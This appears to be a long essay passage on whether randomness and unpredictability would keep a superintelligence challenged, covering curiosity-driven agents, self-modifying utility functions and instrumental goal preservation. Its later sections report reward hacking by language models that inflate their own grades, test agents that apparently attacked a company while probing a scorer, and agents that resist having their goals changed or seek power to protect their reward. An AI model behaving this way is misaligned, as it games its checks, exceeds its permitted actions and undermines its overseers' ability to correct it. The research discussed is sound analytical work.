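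Often the details don't matter. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of automata into blocks and found simpler rules that the blocks followed, for automata in each of Wolfram's classes. They showed that even an irreducible process can be predictable at this coarser level.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

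The remaining limit applies even without chance or chaos. Imagine a machine that answers questions by switching a lamp on for yes and leaving it off for no. Someone asks it whether the lamp will be off at noon, and it has to answer at noon. Switching the lamp on would mean that the lamp is off, and leaving it off would mean that the lamp is on, so either answer would be false, even if someone had told the machine the right answer in advance.

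*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a general version of this. For every device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is some yes-or-no question that it cannot reliably answer. The question need not mention the device. In a deterministic universe, it could be whether tomorrow's world will be in any of the states that can follow from the lamp being off at noon. The lamp determines the answer even though the question is about tomorrow. The proof assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and applies even to computers more powerful than any Turing machine.

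A second machine could answer the question by watching the first one's lamp, but it would have an unanswerable question of its own. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), considers a team of demons with an overseer that chooses which of them should answer. The team also has a question it can't answer, because it counts as one larger device and the theorem applies to it too.

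Wolpert's result refutes Laplace but gives the unpredictability reply very little support. Wolpert points out that the limits often do not matter in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, and for any particular question there could be a device that answers it. His theorem guarantees only that each machine will get at least one question wrong, and that question may be as pointless as the one about the lamp.

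### Getting by without a forecast

The first step of the unpredictability reply is therefore very probably true. Quantum chance is enough to establish it, at least for predictions that anyone could share, if quantum theory is right, nothing can signal faster than light, and experimenters' choices are not rigged. But most of what no mind can predict is detail, and an agent can often get what it wants without it.

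An AI Impacts essay argues that chaos keeps any mind from getting very good at some tasks. Some forecasts are so hard that a superintelligence might make them hardly better than people do, just as it could hardly improve on people at noughts and crosses, which is so easy that they already play it about as well as possible. The essay accepts that averages remain predictable in simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could be better than people at working them out. In more complicated systems, even the averages may change unpredictably. The essay suggests that parts of human behaviour may be like this, which would make people harder to manipulate.

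In reply to the AI Impacts essay, one reader observed that people also cope with chaotic weather by finding ways to handle whatever happens. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball where her flippers can control it, so she doesn't need to calculate where it will be in a minute. Another reader said that a well-designed AI would make plans that didn't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A third doubted that chaos protects anyone from manipulation, since people of ordinary intelligence manipulate each other all the time.

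Someone else went further and said that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push can have an enormous effect. This is true only if the agent knows the system well enough to choose the push. Others objected that nobody can control what they cannot predict, and that a chaotic system soon stops doing what the agent wants once the agent loses contact with it.

Both sides can be right, because steering requires only a short forecast that the agent keeps renewing. Suppose a machine has to hold some quantity at a target value. Its measurements and corrections are accurate to within one unit, and any deviation doubles every day. If it corrects the quantity every day, the deviation never exceeds two units, even over a thousand years. If it stops for ten days, the deviation could reach 1,024 units. The machine can therefore keep the quantity near its target for the next month,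 even though it cannot forecast what the quantity would do if left alone for that long.

Unpredictability limits what a mind can foresee much more than what it can do, because it can also redesign its surroundings so that an unpredictable event no longer matters. A grower who builds a greenhouse has less need to know when it will rain. A superintelligence that depended on solar power could build enough batteries to last through any likely run of cloudy days.

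Unpredictability does limit power in some cases. A person who uses radioactive decay to choose between rock, paper and scissors will win a third of the rounds, on average, against any opponent. One reader of the AI Impacts essay made a similar point about agents in general, who could protect themselves from interference by basing their decisions on good random numbers. A superintelligence could also lose to an event that comes without warning and leaves no time to react. But it could beat the rock-paper-scissors player by changing the game, and it could prepare for many sudden events without knowing when they would come.

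### Whether chance rules out a supreme intelligence

The argument in The Conversation that randomness would stop an intelligence from growing depends on a definition under which a supreme intelligence must be able to predict the future accurately. One consequence, according to the article, is that an AI will not outsmart people by making extremely accurate long-term weather forecasts.

That is probably true of the weather, but the definition requires something close to Laplace's demon, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not. A machine that cannot predict when an atom will decay could still be far better than any human at medicine, engineering or war. The argument also shows at most that intelligence has some ceiling, and it gives no reason to think humans are near it.

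Discovering the hidden variables that Einstein thought quantum theory left out would not be enough to turn a superintelligence into the demon. The article suggests, as an exception to its own argument, that a very advanced intelligence might find these variables and learn that the universe is predictable after all. But Bohmian mechanics already has hidden variables, and its observers can still predict results only with the usual quantum probabilities. If Fankhauser is right, any theory that let observers share better predictions would have to allow signals faster than light or rigged experiments.

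*Limits of the Technological Singularity* makes a similar argument from chaos. It measures intelligence by the ability to predict and plan, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people. But its own chess example suggests otherwise, since a player who finds a better move than her opponent only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70 per cent of the games.

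## Whether the unpredictable leaves anything of interest

Even if nature will always be partly unpredictable, the reply works only if what a mind cannot predict leaves it a challenge, and if a mind with a challenge does not get bored. Work on artificial curiosity is a good test of both claims. An engineer building a machine that explores for the sake of exploring has to define in numbers what makes an observation interesting, and some of the obvious definitions fail badly when what the machine observes is random.

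### Rewarding surprise or rewarding learning

One design rewards an agent for surprise, which measures how improbable an observation was according to the agent's own predictions. If the agent gave an event probability p, the event brings log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens. Heads on a fair coin brings 1 bit, a six on a fair die brings about 2.6 bits, and an event the agent was certain of brings none. An agent rewarded this way goes wherever its predictions are worst.

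In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a curious agent that was rewarded for errors in its predictions. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a later survey of his work, he pointed out that this design optimistically assumed that a predictor with large errors would improve. If the errors come from noise, the predictor never improves, and the agent can keep collecting reward without learning anything. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement, or learning progress, instead.

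His later version measures learning progress by compression. Any pattern in a set of data allows a shorter description of it, so an agent that finds a new pattern can shorten the description of everything it has observed. The interest of a discovery is the number of bits saved:

interest = (length of the old description) − (length of the new description)

Both descriptions have to cover the same data. Otherwise the description would usually get longer simply because the agent had seen more.

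Suppose a machine watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and writes down 1 for each second it is on and 0 for each second it is off. This takes 1,000 bits. If the lamp alternates every second and the machine notices, it can replace the list with something like "on, off, 500 times", which might take 30 bits, so the discovery is worth the 970 bits it saves. After that the lamp is worth nothing more, because the machine already has the pattern and can't shorten the description any further.

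Now suppose that a coin toss decides each second whether the lamp is on. The machine needs about 1,000 bits to describe the list, however long it studies it, so the interest is again zero. A cleverer method of description would hardly ever help, because there are too few short descriptions to cover most of the possible lists. No method can shorten more than one in a thousand of them by more than ten bits.

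Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that always stays in the dark and an agent in front of a screen of white noise. The darkness is perfectly predictable and the noise is perfectly unpredictable, and he calls both boring because neither allows any further compression. An observation is interesting only if it contains a pattern the agent doesn't know yet but can learn.

What counts as noise depends partly on the learner. A program that only counts how often digits follow one another will find nothing to learn in the digits of pi, although a short program can calculate them. A superintelligence would presumably find patterns in some of what people take for noise. That would give it more to learn than people have, but each pattern would be interesting only until the machine had learned it.

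### The noisy TV

Rewarding surprise often works well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and rewarded them only for errors in their own predictions, not for points. Even so, one version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also tended to avoid dying, although nobody penalised them for it. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. When one agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies eventually became so long that the game malfunctioned and began cycling through random background colours.

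Burda and colleagues expected real randomness to cause trouble. A random event surprises even an agent with a perfect model of the world, so an agent rewarded for surprise should look for the most random thing it can find. They had not noticed this behavior in the games, so they built a test based on a well-known thought experiment, the "noisy TV".

The test took place in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a point only for reaching it. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents that also earned a reward for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Two versions of the curious agent learned far more slowly with the television than without it, though in some runs the agent still learned to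 reach the goal consistently.

The television therefore mostly delayed these agents rather than trapping them. They were also rewarded for reaching the goal, and an agent rewarded only for surprise would have had less reason to leave. The test was also small, as Burda and colleagues generally averaged their results over only three runs.

The unpredictability reply is right that a machine that wants surprise will always have something to do, because nature will always surprise it. But the machine may only be switching between random signals, and no amount of skill makes one random signal a better choice than another. In that case, the machine avoids boredom without having a challenge, contrary to the reply.

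### Teaching a machine to ignore noise

Engineers have tried several ways to stop curious agents from watching the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares a new method with six earlier ones. One method has the agent predict only the features of the scene that its own actions affect. Burda and colleagues had already used this in one of their two agents, but it failed to prevent the slowdown, presumably because the agent could change the channel. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent for going where they disagree. After seeing enough static, the predictors should all settle on the same average guess, so watching it no longer earns a reward. A third method estimates how noisy each part of the world is and subtracts that amount from the reward for surprise.

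According to Hou and colleagues, many of these methods need a lot of data before they can distinguish noise from something the agent has yet to learn, so noise dominates early exploration. Their method rewards learning progress. One neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and another estimates the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The agent's reward is that estimate minus the current version's error. When the agent watches static, training doesn't reduce the prediction error, so the reward averages about zero.

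The simplest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of some digit from 2 to 9. With the new method, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random pictures for a while. A method that rewards pictures unlike those the agent has already seen gave higher rewards for the random ones throughout.

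The results in larger environments are more mixed. In a maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agent reached an average of 1,434 when one wall displayed static, more than any rival. Without the static, one rival did slightly better. In a task with a simulated car in a valley, the learning-progress agent explored 77 per cent of the possible situations without noise, and four of its six rivals explored more. With noise, it explored 67 per cent, more than any rival. But the next best method reached 61 per cent, and the learning-progress agent's own results varied between runs by more than that difference. The agent that predicted only what it could affect fell from 91 per cent without noise to 13 per cent with it.

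The most suggestive result for the boredom argument comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent has to go a long way before it scores. The learning-progress agent's curiosity reward gradually declined as it exhausted the part of the game it could reach. After about 20 million steps, it reached a new area and the reward rose sharply. A television in the area it already knew would not have raised the reward.

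### How much there is to learn from a coin

Surprise and learning can differ greatly, as a coin shows. Suppose the coin is fair, but a learner knows only that it has some fixed chance of landing heads, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Each toss carries about 1 bit of surprise, because the learner can never do better than a fifty-fifty guess.

The learner does find out something about the bias, however. Its information gain, which measures how far the tosses have moved its beliefs from where they started, is roughly

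½ log₂(n) − 1 bits

after n tosses, once n is fairly large. Each bit roughly halves the range in which the bias probably lies.

| Tosses | Total surprise | Total gained about the bias | Range that probably contains the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,000 bits | about 4 bits | 47 to 53 per cent |
| 1 million | about 1 million bits | about 9 bits | 49.9 to 50.1 per cent |
| 1 billion | about 1 billion bits | about 14 bits | 49.997 to 50.003 per cent |

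Each further bit requires four times as many tosses. At one toss a second, the learner gets its first nine bits in about 12 days but needs about 150,000 years to reach twenty. An agent that wanted to learn would therefore have good reason to leave within a week or two, while one that wanted surprise would find the coin equally rewarding throughout.

The gain in this example never quite stops, because the learner can always measure the bias more finely. But the total gain is limited if there are only a few possibilities. Suppose the coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. The first toss provides 0.31 bits of information on average, the second 0.24 and the third 0.17. The expected total can never exceed 1 bit, because the learner started with only one yes-or-no question to answer. With eight equally likely possibilities, the limit would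 be 3 bits.

### An agent that wants only knowledge

Several theorists have studied an ideal agent whose only final goal is knowledge. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau described an early version in 2011. It sought observations it considered improbable, which makes sense in a world without chance, where each hypothesis predicts exactly what will happen. An observation that surprises the agent then always rules out at least one hypothesis. In a world with chance, an observation can be very improbable without ruling out any hypothesis.

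In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent might mistake noise for information and stare at television static forever. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes such agents as "hooked on noise".

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that seeks information but isn't drawn to random noise. The agent assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible, including every one that a computer program could describe. An environment is a set of rules that gives the odds of each observation, based on everything that has happened and what the agent does. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to change these probabilities most. If all the environments give the same odds for each pattern of static on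 a television, watching it changes none of the probabilities, so the agent doesn't count the static as information.

The agent also avoids traps it could never escape. A different goal could easily lead a machine into one, which is relevant to the fear that a machine might withdraw. Orseau explained in the interview that an agent whose only goal was to predict its observations correctly might deliberately enter a state in which nothing ever changed, because all its predictions would then be right. The knowledge-seeking agent gives such a state no value, since it would learn nothing there.

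Whether this agent can run out of things to learn depends on how uncertain it is at the start. That uncertainty, measured as entropy, was 1 bit for the coin with two possibilities and 3 bits for the coin with eight. Entropy can also be finite for an infinite list of environments, if the probabilities shrink fast enough along the list. Whenever the entropy is finite, the agent's total expected gain is finite too. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves such a limit for an agent that explores by letting a human mentor take over.

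The usual way to set the probabilities does not satisfy this condition. It halves an environment's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. In a simplified picture, all the environments with programs k bits long might share a total probability proportional to 1/k². Identifying one of them takes about k bits, so together they add about k × 1/k² = 1/k bits to the entropy. Adding this up over all program lengths gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit, so the entropy is infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) makes the entropy finite by penalising long programs slightly more.

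Their agent mostly pursues an ordinary reward, but it sometimes explores, and is more likely to when it expects to learn more. They proved that its probability of exploring falls to zero, assuming the true environment is on the agent's list and has some probability from the start. If the agent also doesn't become more and more farsighted over time, its performance approaches the best possible. By then it has lost its curiosity because it has learned what it needed, and it keeps collecting reward.

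An agent can keep exploring forever even if its probability of exploring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It will explore infinitely often, but only about 14 times in its first million steps.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that agents that want only knowledge never have to balance exploring against exploiting and can devote themselves entirely to exploration. They fit the boredom argument best because they have no other reward. If no action could teach such an agent anything, it would have no reason to prefer any action to doing nothing. Until then, it would keep choosing whichever action taught it most, even if it learned only a trillionth of a bit, so it could learn less and less for a very long time without having a reason to stop.

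### When chance makes something worth learning

Chance in nature often has lasting results, and these can contain new patterns. People who say that nature will always leave a superintelligence something to do are probably thinking of such results rather than of random noise like static.

A random event can become worth learning about if its result lasts. Suppose a country tosses a coin to decide which side of the road to drive on. The toss produces one random bit. A visitor who records the side used by each of 1,000 cars, without noticing any rule, needs 1,000 bits. Once she notices that all the cars use the same side, she needs one bit for the side and a few more to state the rule.

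Evolution does this on a much larger scale. Mutations happen by chance, natural selection keeps some of them, and reproduction copies those into billions of bodies. Nobody could have predicted orchids from the state of the Earth three billion years ago, but a botanist today can learn a great deal about them. Languages, legal systems and family recipes also contain accidents that people later copied.

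The coin can be changed to work similarly. Suppose that after every 1,000 tosses, someone replaces it with a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A learner that knows about the replacements gains a little over 4 bits, on average, about each new coin. In a million tosses it gains more than 4,000 bits, compared with about 9 from a single fair coin, and the average gain per coin never falls. If the bias drifted slowly instead, the learner would also have to keep revising its estimate.

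The change has to be slow enough for the learner to use what it learns. If someone replaced the coin after every toss, the results would look exactly like those of one fair coin, and nothing learned from one toss would help the learner predict the next.

So chance can supply endless new facts, but these facts are not necessarily a challenge. The learner finds the bias of every coin by counting heads, and after the first few coins it has nothing left to learn about the method. It is like the girl who can multiply any two numbers by the same procedure.

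The knowledge-seeking agent would not even count the new biases as knowledge. It treats the whole arrangement as a single environment with a simple rule, that a new bias is drawn at random every 1,000 tosses. Once it is sure of the rule, each new bias is a chance event whose odds it already knows. Schmidhuber's formula gives the same result for an agent whose method of description already allows for replacement coins, since the method no longer improves. The knowledge-seeking agent's total gain can be finite even in a world that never stops changing, because the gain includes only what it learns about the world's rules, not the particular events that happen under them.

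If the knowledge-seeking agent knew the exact laws of physics, it would gain nothing from the evolution of a new species, which would be one more outcome with known odds. Most biologists would still be interested in orchids if they knew those laws. The ideal agent differs from them because it has unlimited computing power. It immediately works out everything that follows from the laws and from what it has seen, so it has nothing left to work out about an orchid.

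No real machine could do that. Orseau's agent and the one designed by Cohen and colleagues are mathematical ideals that no computer could run exactly, and Schmidhuber defines interest for an observer with limited computing power. A real superintelligence that knew the laws of physics might still have to study how a particular flower attracts a particular wasp, and could do so well or badly. Chance can therefore keep producing real challenges for such a machine.

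This supports a weaker form of the reply's second step, that some unpredictable events leave a challenge, provided that their results last, contain patterns, and are too complicated for the machine to understand at a glance. The challenge is to work out the consequences, as in mathematics, and chance only supplies new cases. The machine could also produce new cases itself, without waiting for nature, by feeding random numbers into a simulated world and letting it evolve.

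Other minds may keep a superintelligence interested. Schmidhuber describes a system from 1997 in which two programs bet against each other. Each could propose an experiment, written as a short program, and bet on the result. If the other accepted, the system ran the experiment and the loser paid the winner. Neither could expect to gain from betting on a coin toss, but either could profit from a pattern that only it had found, until the other learned it. Both therefore had a reason to keep finding new patterns. The arrangement works best between opponents of similar ability, such as two superintelligences.

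### How long the supply could last

Anything that produces lasting patterns needs energy. Nearly all life on Earth depends on sunlight, and a simulated world depends on its computer's power supply. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out in about 100 trillion years. A civilisation could store fuel and last longer, but not forever if Krauss and Starkman are right about the limits on computing.

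Suppose a superintelligence spent 10^30 bits of processing on each new thing it studied. That is a generous allowance, equal to a billion billion bits a second for about 30,000 years. With the estimated total of about 10^120 bits of processing, it could still study roughly 10^90 things. If it also had to simulate them, that would use some of the same processing, and the number would be smaller but probably still enormous.

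Unpredictability alone would not keep a mind interested. Matter at any temperature above absolute zero has thermal noise, so its particles would keep moving unpredictably long after there was no energy left to make anything new. Watching them would be as dull as watching static on a detuned television.

### Coping as a challenge

A defender of the reply might say that chance events can challenge a superintelligence even if it learns nothing from them, because it will always have to deal with them. Storms will damage its solar panels and dust will get into its fans. Whether coping with a disturbance is a challenge depends on what kind it is.

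Suppose a machine has to keep the temperature of its coolant at a target. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the coolant is above the target at time t, and let u(t) be the machine's correction. A random push then changes the temperature as well:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + noise

The pushes average zero, and nothing in the past helps to predict them. The machine wants the squared deviation to be as small as possible on average. Whatever it does, the expected squared deviation at the next step is

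(x(t) + u(t))² + V

where V is the average squared size of a push. The machine can do nothing about V, but it can make the first term zero by choosing u(t) = −x(t). If the coolant is three degrees too warm, it cools it by three degrees. As long as corrections are free and can be as large as necessary, no rule does better, and a more intelligent machine could not improve on it. The machine doesn't even need to know how large the pushes are.

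Suppose each push is one degree up or one degree down, with equal probability. If the machine did nothing, the coolant would typically be about 100 degrees off target after 10,000 steps. With the rule, it is never more than one degree off. The machine has to correct the temperature at every step, forever, and each correction matters. But like washing dishes, the task is not a challenge, because there is nothing new to work out and a cheap thermostat could do it.

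A more realistic version of the problem gives the machine more to work out, though usually only once. If corrections use energy, the machine has to balance that energy against the deviation. If it gives equal weight to the square of the correction and the square of the deviation, the best long-run rule is to correct about 62 per cent of the deviation each time. If the pushes follow a pattern, such as a daily cycle, the machine can learn the pattern and correct for it in advance. If it doesn't know how strongly its cooling system acts, it can find out by trying it. In each case it ends up with a fixed rule that it has to follow for as long as the disturbances continue.

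### Disturbances nobody foresaw

The case is different when the machine faces a kind of disturbance it has not allowed for. Suppose a repair robot reconnects the cooling system backwards, so that every attempt to cool the coolant heats it. The rule that was the best possible now doubles the deviation at every step. Even without further disturbances, a deviation of one degree grows to more than 1,000 degrees after ten steps, unless the system fails first. The machine has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and change its rule before the fault does too much damage. Skill and effort make a large difference to the result, so this is clearly a challenge.

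People have faced natural disturbances like this. In 1859, a solar storm sent electric currents through telegraph lines, and some operators got shocks from their own equipment. Probably few of them expected trouble from the Sun. Today, space agencies watch for such storms, and power grid operators have procedures for them. The next large storm could do a lot of damage, but it won't puzzle anyone in the same way.

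A mind that remembers each kind of disturbance it meets can be surprised by that kind only once. A superintelligence would also foresee more kinds than people do, and it could protect itself against many it had never identified, for example by keeping spare parts and backup copies in several places. The better it is at this, the fewer such challenges it will have. Nobody knows how many kinds of disturbance nature can produce, so some might always remain. An intelligent opponent would be a more reliable source of challenges, because it could look for disturbances the machine had not thought of.

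Rare challenges might not prevent boredom. According to Schmidhuber, a machine rewarded for learning progress gets bored with things it cannot yet compress if experience suggests that it never will, or if it could learn something else with less effort. Such a machine could work for a thousand years on a problem it was able to solve, make no progress it could measure, and get no curiosity reward. It would have a challenge but no interest in it, which contradicts the third step of the reply.

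Long gaps between challenges would have a similar effect. A warehouse guard may face a clever burglar once in ten years. That night will test her abilities, but knowing that it might come doesn't make the other nights interesting. A superintelligence that had prepared for nearly everything could be in her position for millions of years at a time, if it disliked waiting.

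## What a superintelligence would do with nothing left to solve

The warehouse guard could read through her dull nights, ask for a transfer, fall asleep or resign. Under the withdrawal premise, a bored superintelligence has only the equivalents of the last two options, becoming inactive or shutting down. But it might also keep working without interest, as many bored people do, or change its own desires so that something interested it again.

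*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) contains the most detailed argument that superintelligences would stop acting. In it, Menezes argues that any superintelligence people design will eventually find out how to rewrite its own utility function and will then do nothing, for reasons that do not depend on boredom.

### A puzzle with a shortcut

Menezes's example is a sliding-block puzzle, with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. A program has to slide the tiles into order. Its score is

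100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not,

where n is the number of moves so far. The shortest solution in his example takes two moves, so the best honest score is 98.

Menezes then also lets the program replace its scoring rule, which means it could choose one that awards infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No solution can beat that, so the program changes the rule and never moves another tile. Menezes thinks the same would happen to any designed machine that maximises a utility function, unless conscious beings turn out to act in ways that maximising a utility function can't explain. Locking the function away would only delay the change, because a superintelligence could by definition get past any lock a human could devise.

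If he is right, the boredom argument reaches a true conclusion from irrelevant premises. The program stops while the puzzle is still unsolved, and it needs no capacity for boredom to do so. His conclusion is also less comforting than it sounds, because a machine that is clever enough to threaten people but can't yet break the lock will keep pursuing its original goal. A better lock therefore makes the dangerous period longer.

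The weak point is the comparison between 98 and infinity, because the two scores come from different rules. When the program decides whether to change the rule, it has only the original one. Under that rule, solving the puzzle scores 98. If the change counts as one move, changing the rule and then stopping scores −1, because the tiles are still unordered after that move. A program that used its current rule to choose would therefore solve the puzzle.

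A father whose daughter is ill might face a similar choice if someone offered him a pill that would make him perfectly content whether or not she recovers. If he took it, he would stop looking for a doctor. He has good reason to refuse, since he wants her to get well and the pill would make that less likely.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically which agents would change their own utility functions. One kind, which they call hedonistic, values each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. Their example is a chess program that earns between 0 and 1 for each move and finds a bug that lets it make its utility function always return 1. If it expects to average 0.6 by playing honestly, the next hundred moves are worth 60 points, but changing the function makes them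 worth 100, so it makes the change.

By contrast, an agent that values the future by its present utility function still counts the honest moves as 60 points, but counts a hundred moves spent idly awarding itself points as roughly nothing. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent leaves its goal unchanged even if it can rewrite itself at any time, provided it also foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour. Without that foresight, an agent might damage its goal by accident.

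Menezes is therefore right about hedonistic agents but wrong to extend the result to every designed machine. Even a hedonistic agent might not become inert. After the chess program has changed its function, someone could change it back and the program would lose points, so Everitt and colleagues note that it would still have to prevent this. Menezes's program avoids the problem only because its score is infinite. One moment at infinity makes the total infinite, and no later loss can reduce it. With any finite maximum, the program would still have a reason to protect its changed function.

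### Why evolved minds might keep going

Menezes makes an exception for minds that evolve. Evolution has no written utility function, but it works as if its goal were persistence, because only successful replicators are still around. He thinks pain, hunger, loneliness and boredom roughly guide humans toward that goal. A variant that made people do nothing would soon die out. So Menezes, like Elpidorou, associates boredom with minds that keep acting. He expects an evolved superintelligence to put persistence above everything else, which would make it dangerous to humans.

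This exception is less secure than Menezes suggests. Selection removes inert individuals only if others outlive and replace them. A superintelligence that had evolved but no longer had rivals could rewrite its desires and stay inactive for as long as its power supply lasted. Menezes also says that the goal of persistence belongs to the species, not to each organism. Evolved individuals can therefore pursue other goals, as some people do when they use contraception or take heroin.

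Under Menezes's classification, today's language models count as designed rather than evolved. Engineers train them with back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors. Menezes considers this adaptation but not evolution, because it doesn't give the network the goal of persisting.

### Keeping the same goal

Everitt and colleagues were formalising an older argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them, including a tendency to preserve its utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the subject, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants,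 so it has a strong reason to resist the change.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that considers whether its goal is too dull. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine that makes paperclips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal would nearly always lead to more.

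Omohundro describes exceptions, in which a machine might change its own goals. One is an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows the change to its enemies to deter them from attacking. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he suggests that a very poor machine might accept payment to promote somebody's products, or that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In each case the machine's present goals favour the change. Boredom could be such a reason only if the machine already wanted not to be bored, or if boredom made it worse at its work.

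*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the argument more directly by disputing the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. By the time an agent stops pursuing a goal it has dropped, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Someone who gives up wanting to be a concert pianist isn't irrational for skipping practice the next day.

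This objection may show that rationality doesn't require a machine to preserve its goals, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to drop them. Whether a machine drops a goal depends on how it chooses, and one that ranks its options by the number of paperclips they lead to will rank dropping its goal very low. A machine whose goals are less neatly fixed could drift without making a mistake, but it might drift towards any goal, not only towards idleness.

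### When the reward is the goal

Omohundro accepts that some machines would prefer to increase their score directly rather than do the task it measures. A chess robot, for example, will have a counter that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing chess. But changing the counter achieves nothing if its utility function is based on actual games won.

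AI researchers call the shortcut wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a lever to stimulate themselves. A machine might do something similar because engineers rarely write its goal down. They train it on a reward signal, and it may learn to pursue the signal instead of what they meant to reward.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, an opportunity to do this. The models had to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds in three ways. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In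 the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, it soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since its self-grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward. When the grades were the reward, the gap grew to about 0.92. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20.

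The model's incentive to give itself a perfect grade doesn't fade over time. If honest work scores at most 0.8 on average, and a perfect grade is always available and scores 1, each round of honest work loses at least 0.2 of a point on average. The model can't make up the loss later, because nothing scores more than 1. Its best policy is therefore to give itself a perfect grade every time, however much or little it values future reward.

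Llama came closest to withdrawal in these experiments, because it mostly gave up on the task. But its summaries were still bad when it did so, so it hadn't run out of challenges. Mistral got 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can wirehead and still work. The result doesn't show that either model wanted reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a high reward, so it would produce inflated grades even in a model that had no view about reward. These were small models with a very simple way to cheat, and a larger one might resist cheating or cheat less obviously.

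An AI agent that cares about its score and has no honest way to raise it may become more active. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents received some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

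Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that controlled its own reward would also have work to do. It would want the reward to continue for as long as possible, so it would need power, spare hardware and protection from anyone who might interfere. It would have given up its original task, but from outside it might look as busy as the cube-maker.

### A job that is never certainly finished

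All these machines could always use more time to further their goals. The withdrawal premise looks more plausible for a machine with a goal it can complete, such as making a thousand titanium cubes. Once it had made them, it would seem to have nothing more to do.

Bostrom argues in the same book that it might never stop. He gives the example of an AI that has to make a million paperclips. Its evidence that it has made them comes from cameras, counters and memories that could be wrong, so a sensible reasoner would never put the chance of a mistake at exactly zero. If the AI wants only to maximise the probability that it has succeeded, it should count again, then build better counting instruments, and perhaps make some extra paperclips in case a few were defective.

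Suppose the cube-maker gets one point if at least a thousand good cubes exist and nothing otherwise, and that after its first count there is a 1 per cent chance that it has failed. Each further check lets it find and repair errors, which removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The first check is then worth 0.009 of a point, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The values shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the machine has no other use for its time and energy, another check is worth making even for a billionth of a point.

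A small penalty for each check would make the machine stop. If every check loses it 0.00001 of a point, the first three are still worth making, but the fourth would gain only 0.000009, so the machine stops after three. However, designers have to include the penalty, and it has to cover everything they would mind the machine using. Bostrom also considers telling an AI to stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. He warns that this doesn't guarantee moderation, because an enormous and wasteful plan would also meet the target.

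The limited precision of real computers probably wouldn't solve the problem. An ordinary 64-bit number can't represent the difference between a probability of 1 and one that is 10⁻¹⁷ lower, but a machine could track much smaller doubts if it stored the probability that it was wrong instead of the probability that it was right. A superintelligence that cared about the difference would presumably do that.

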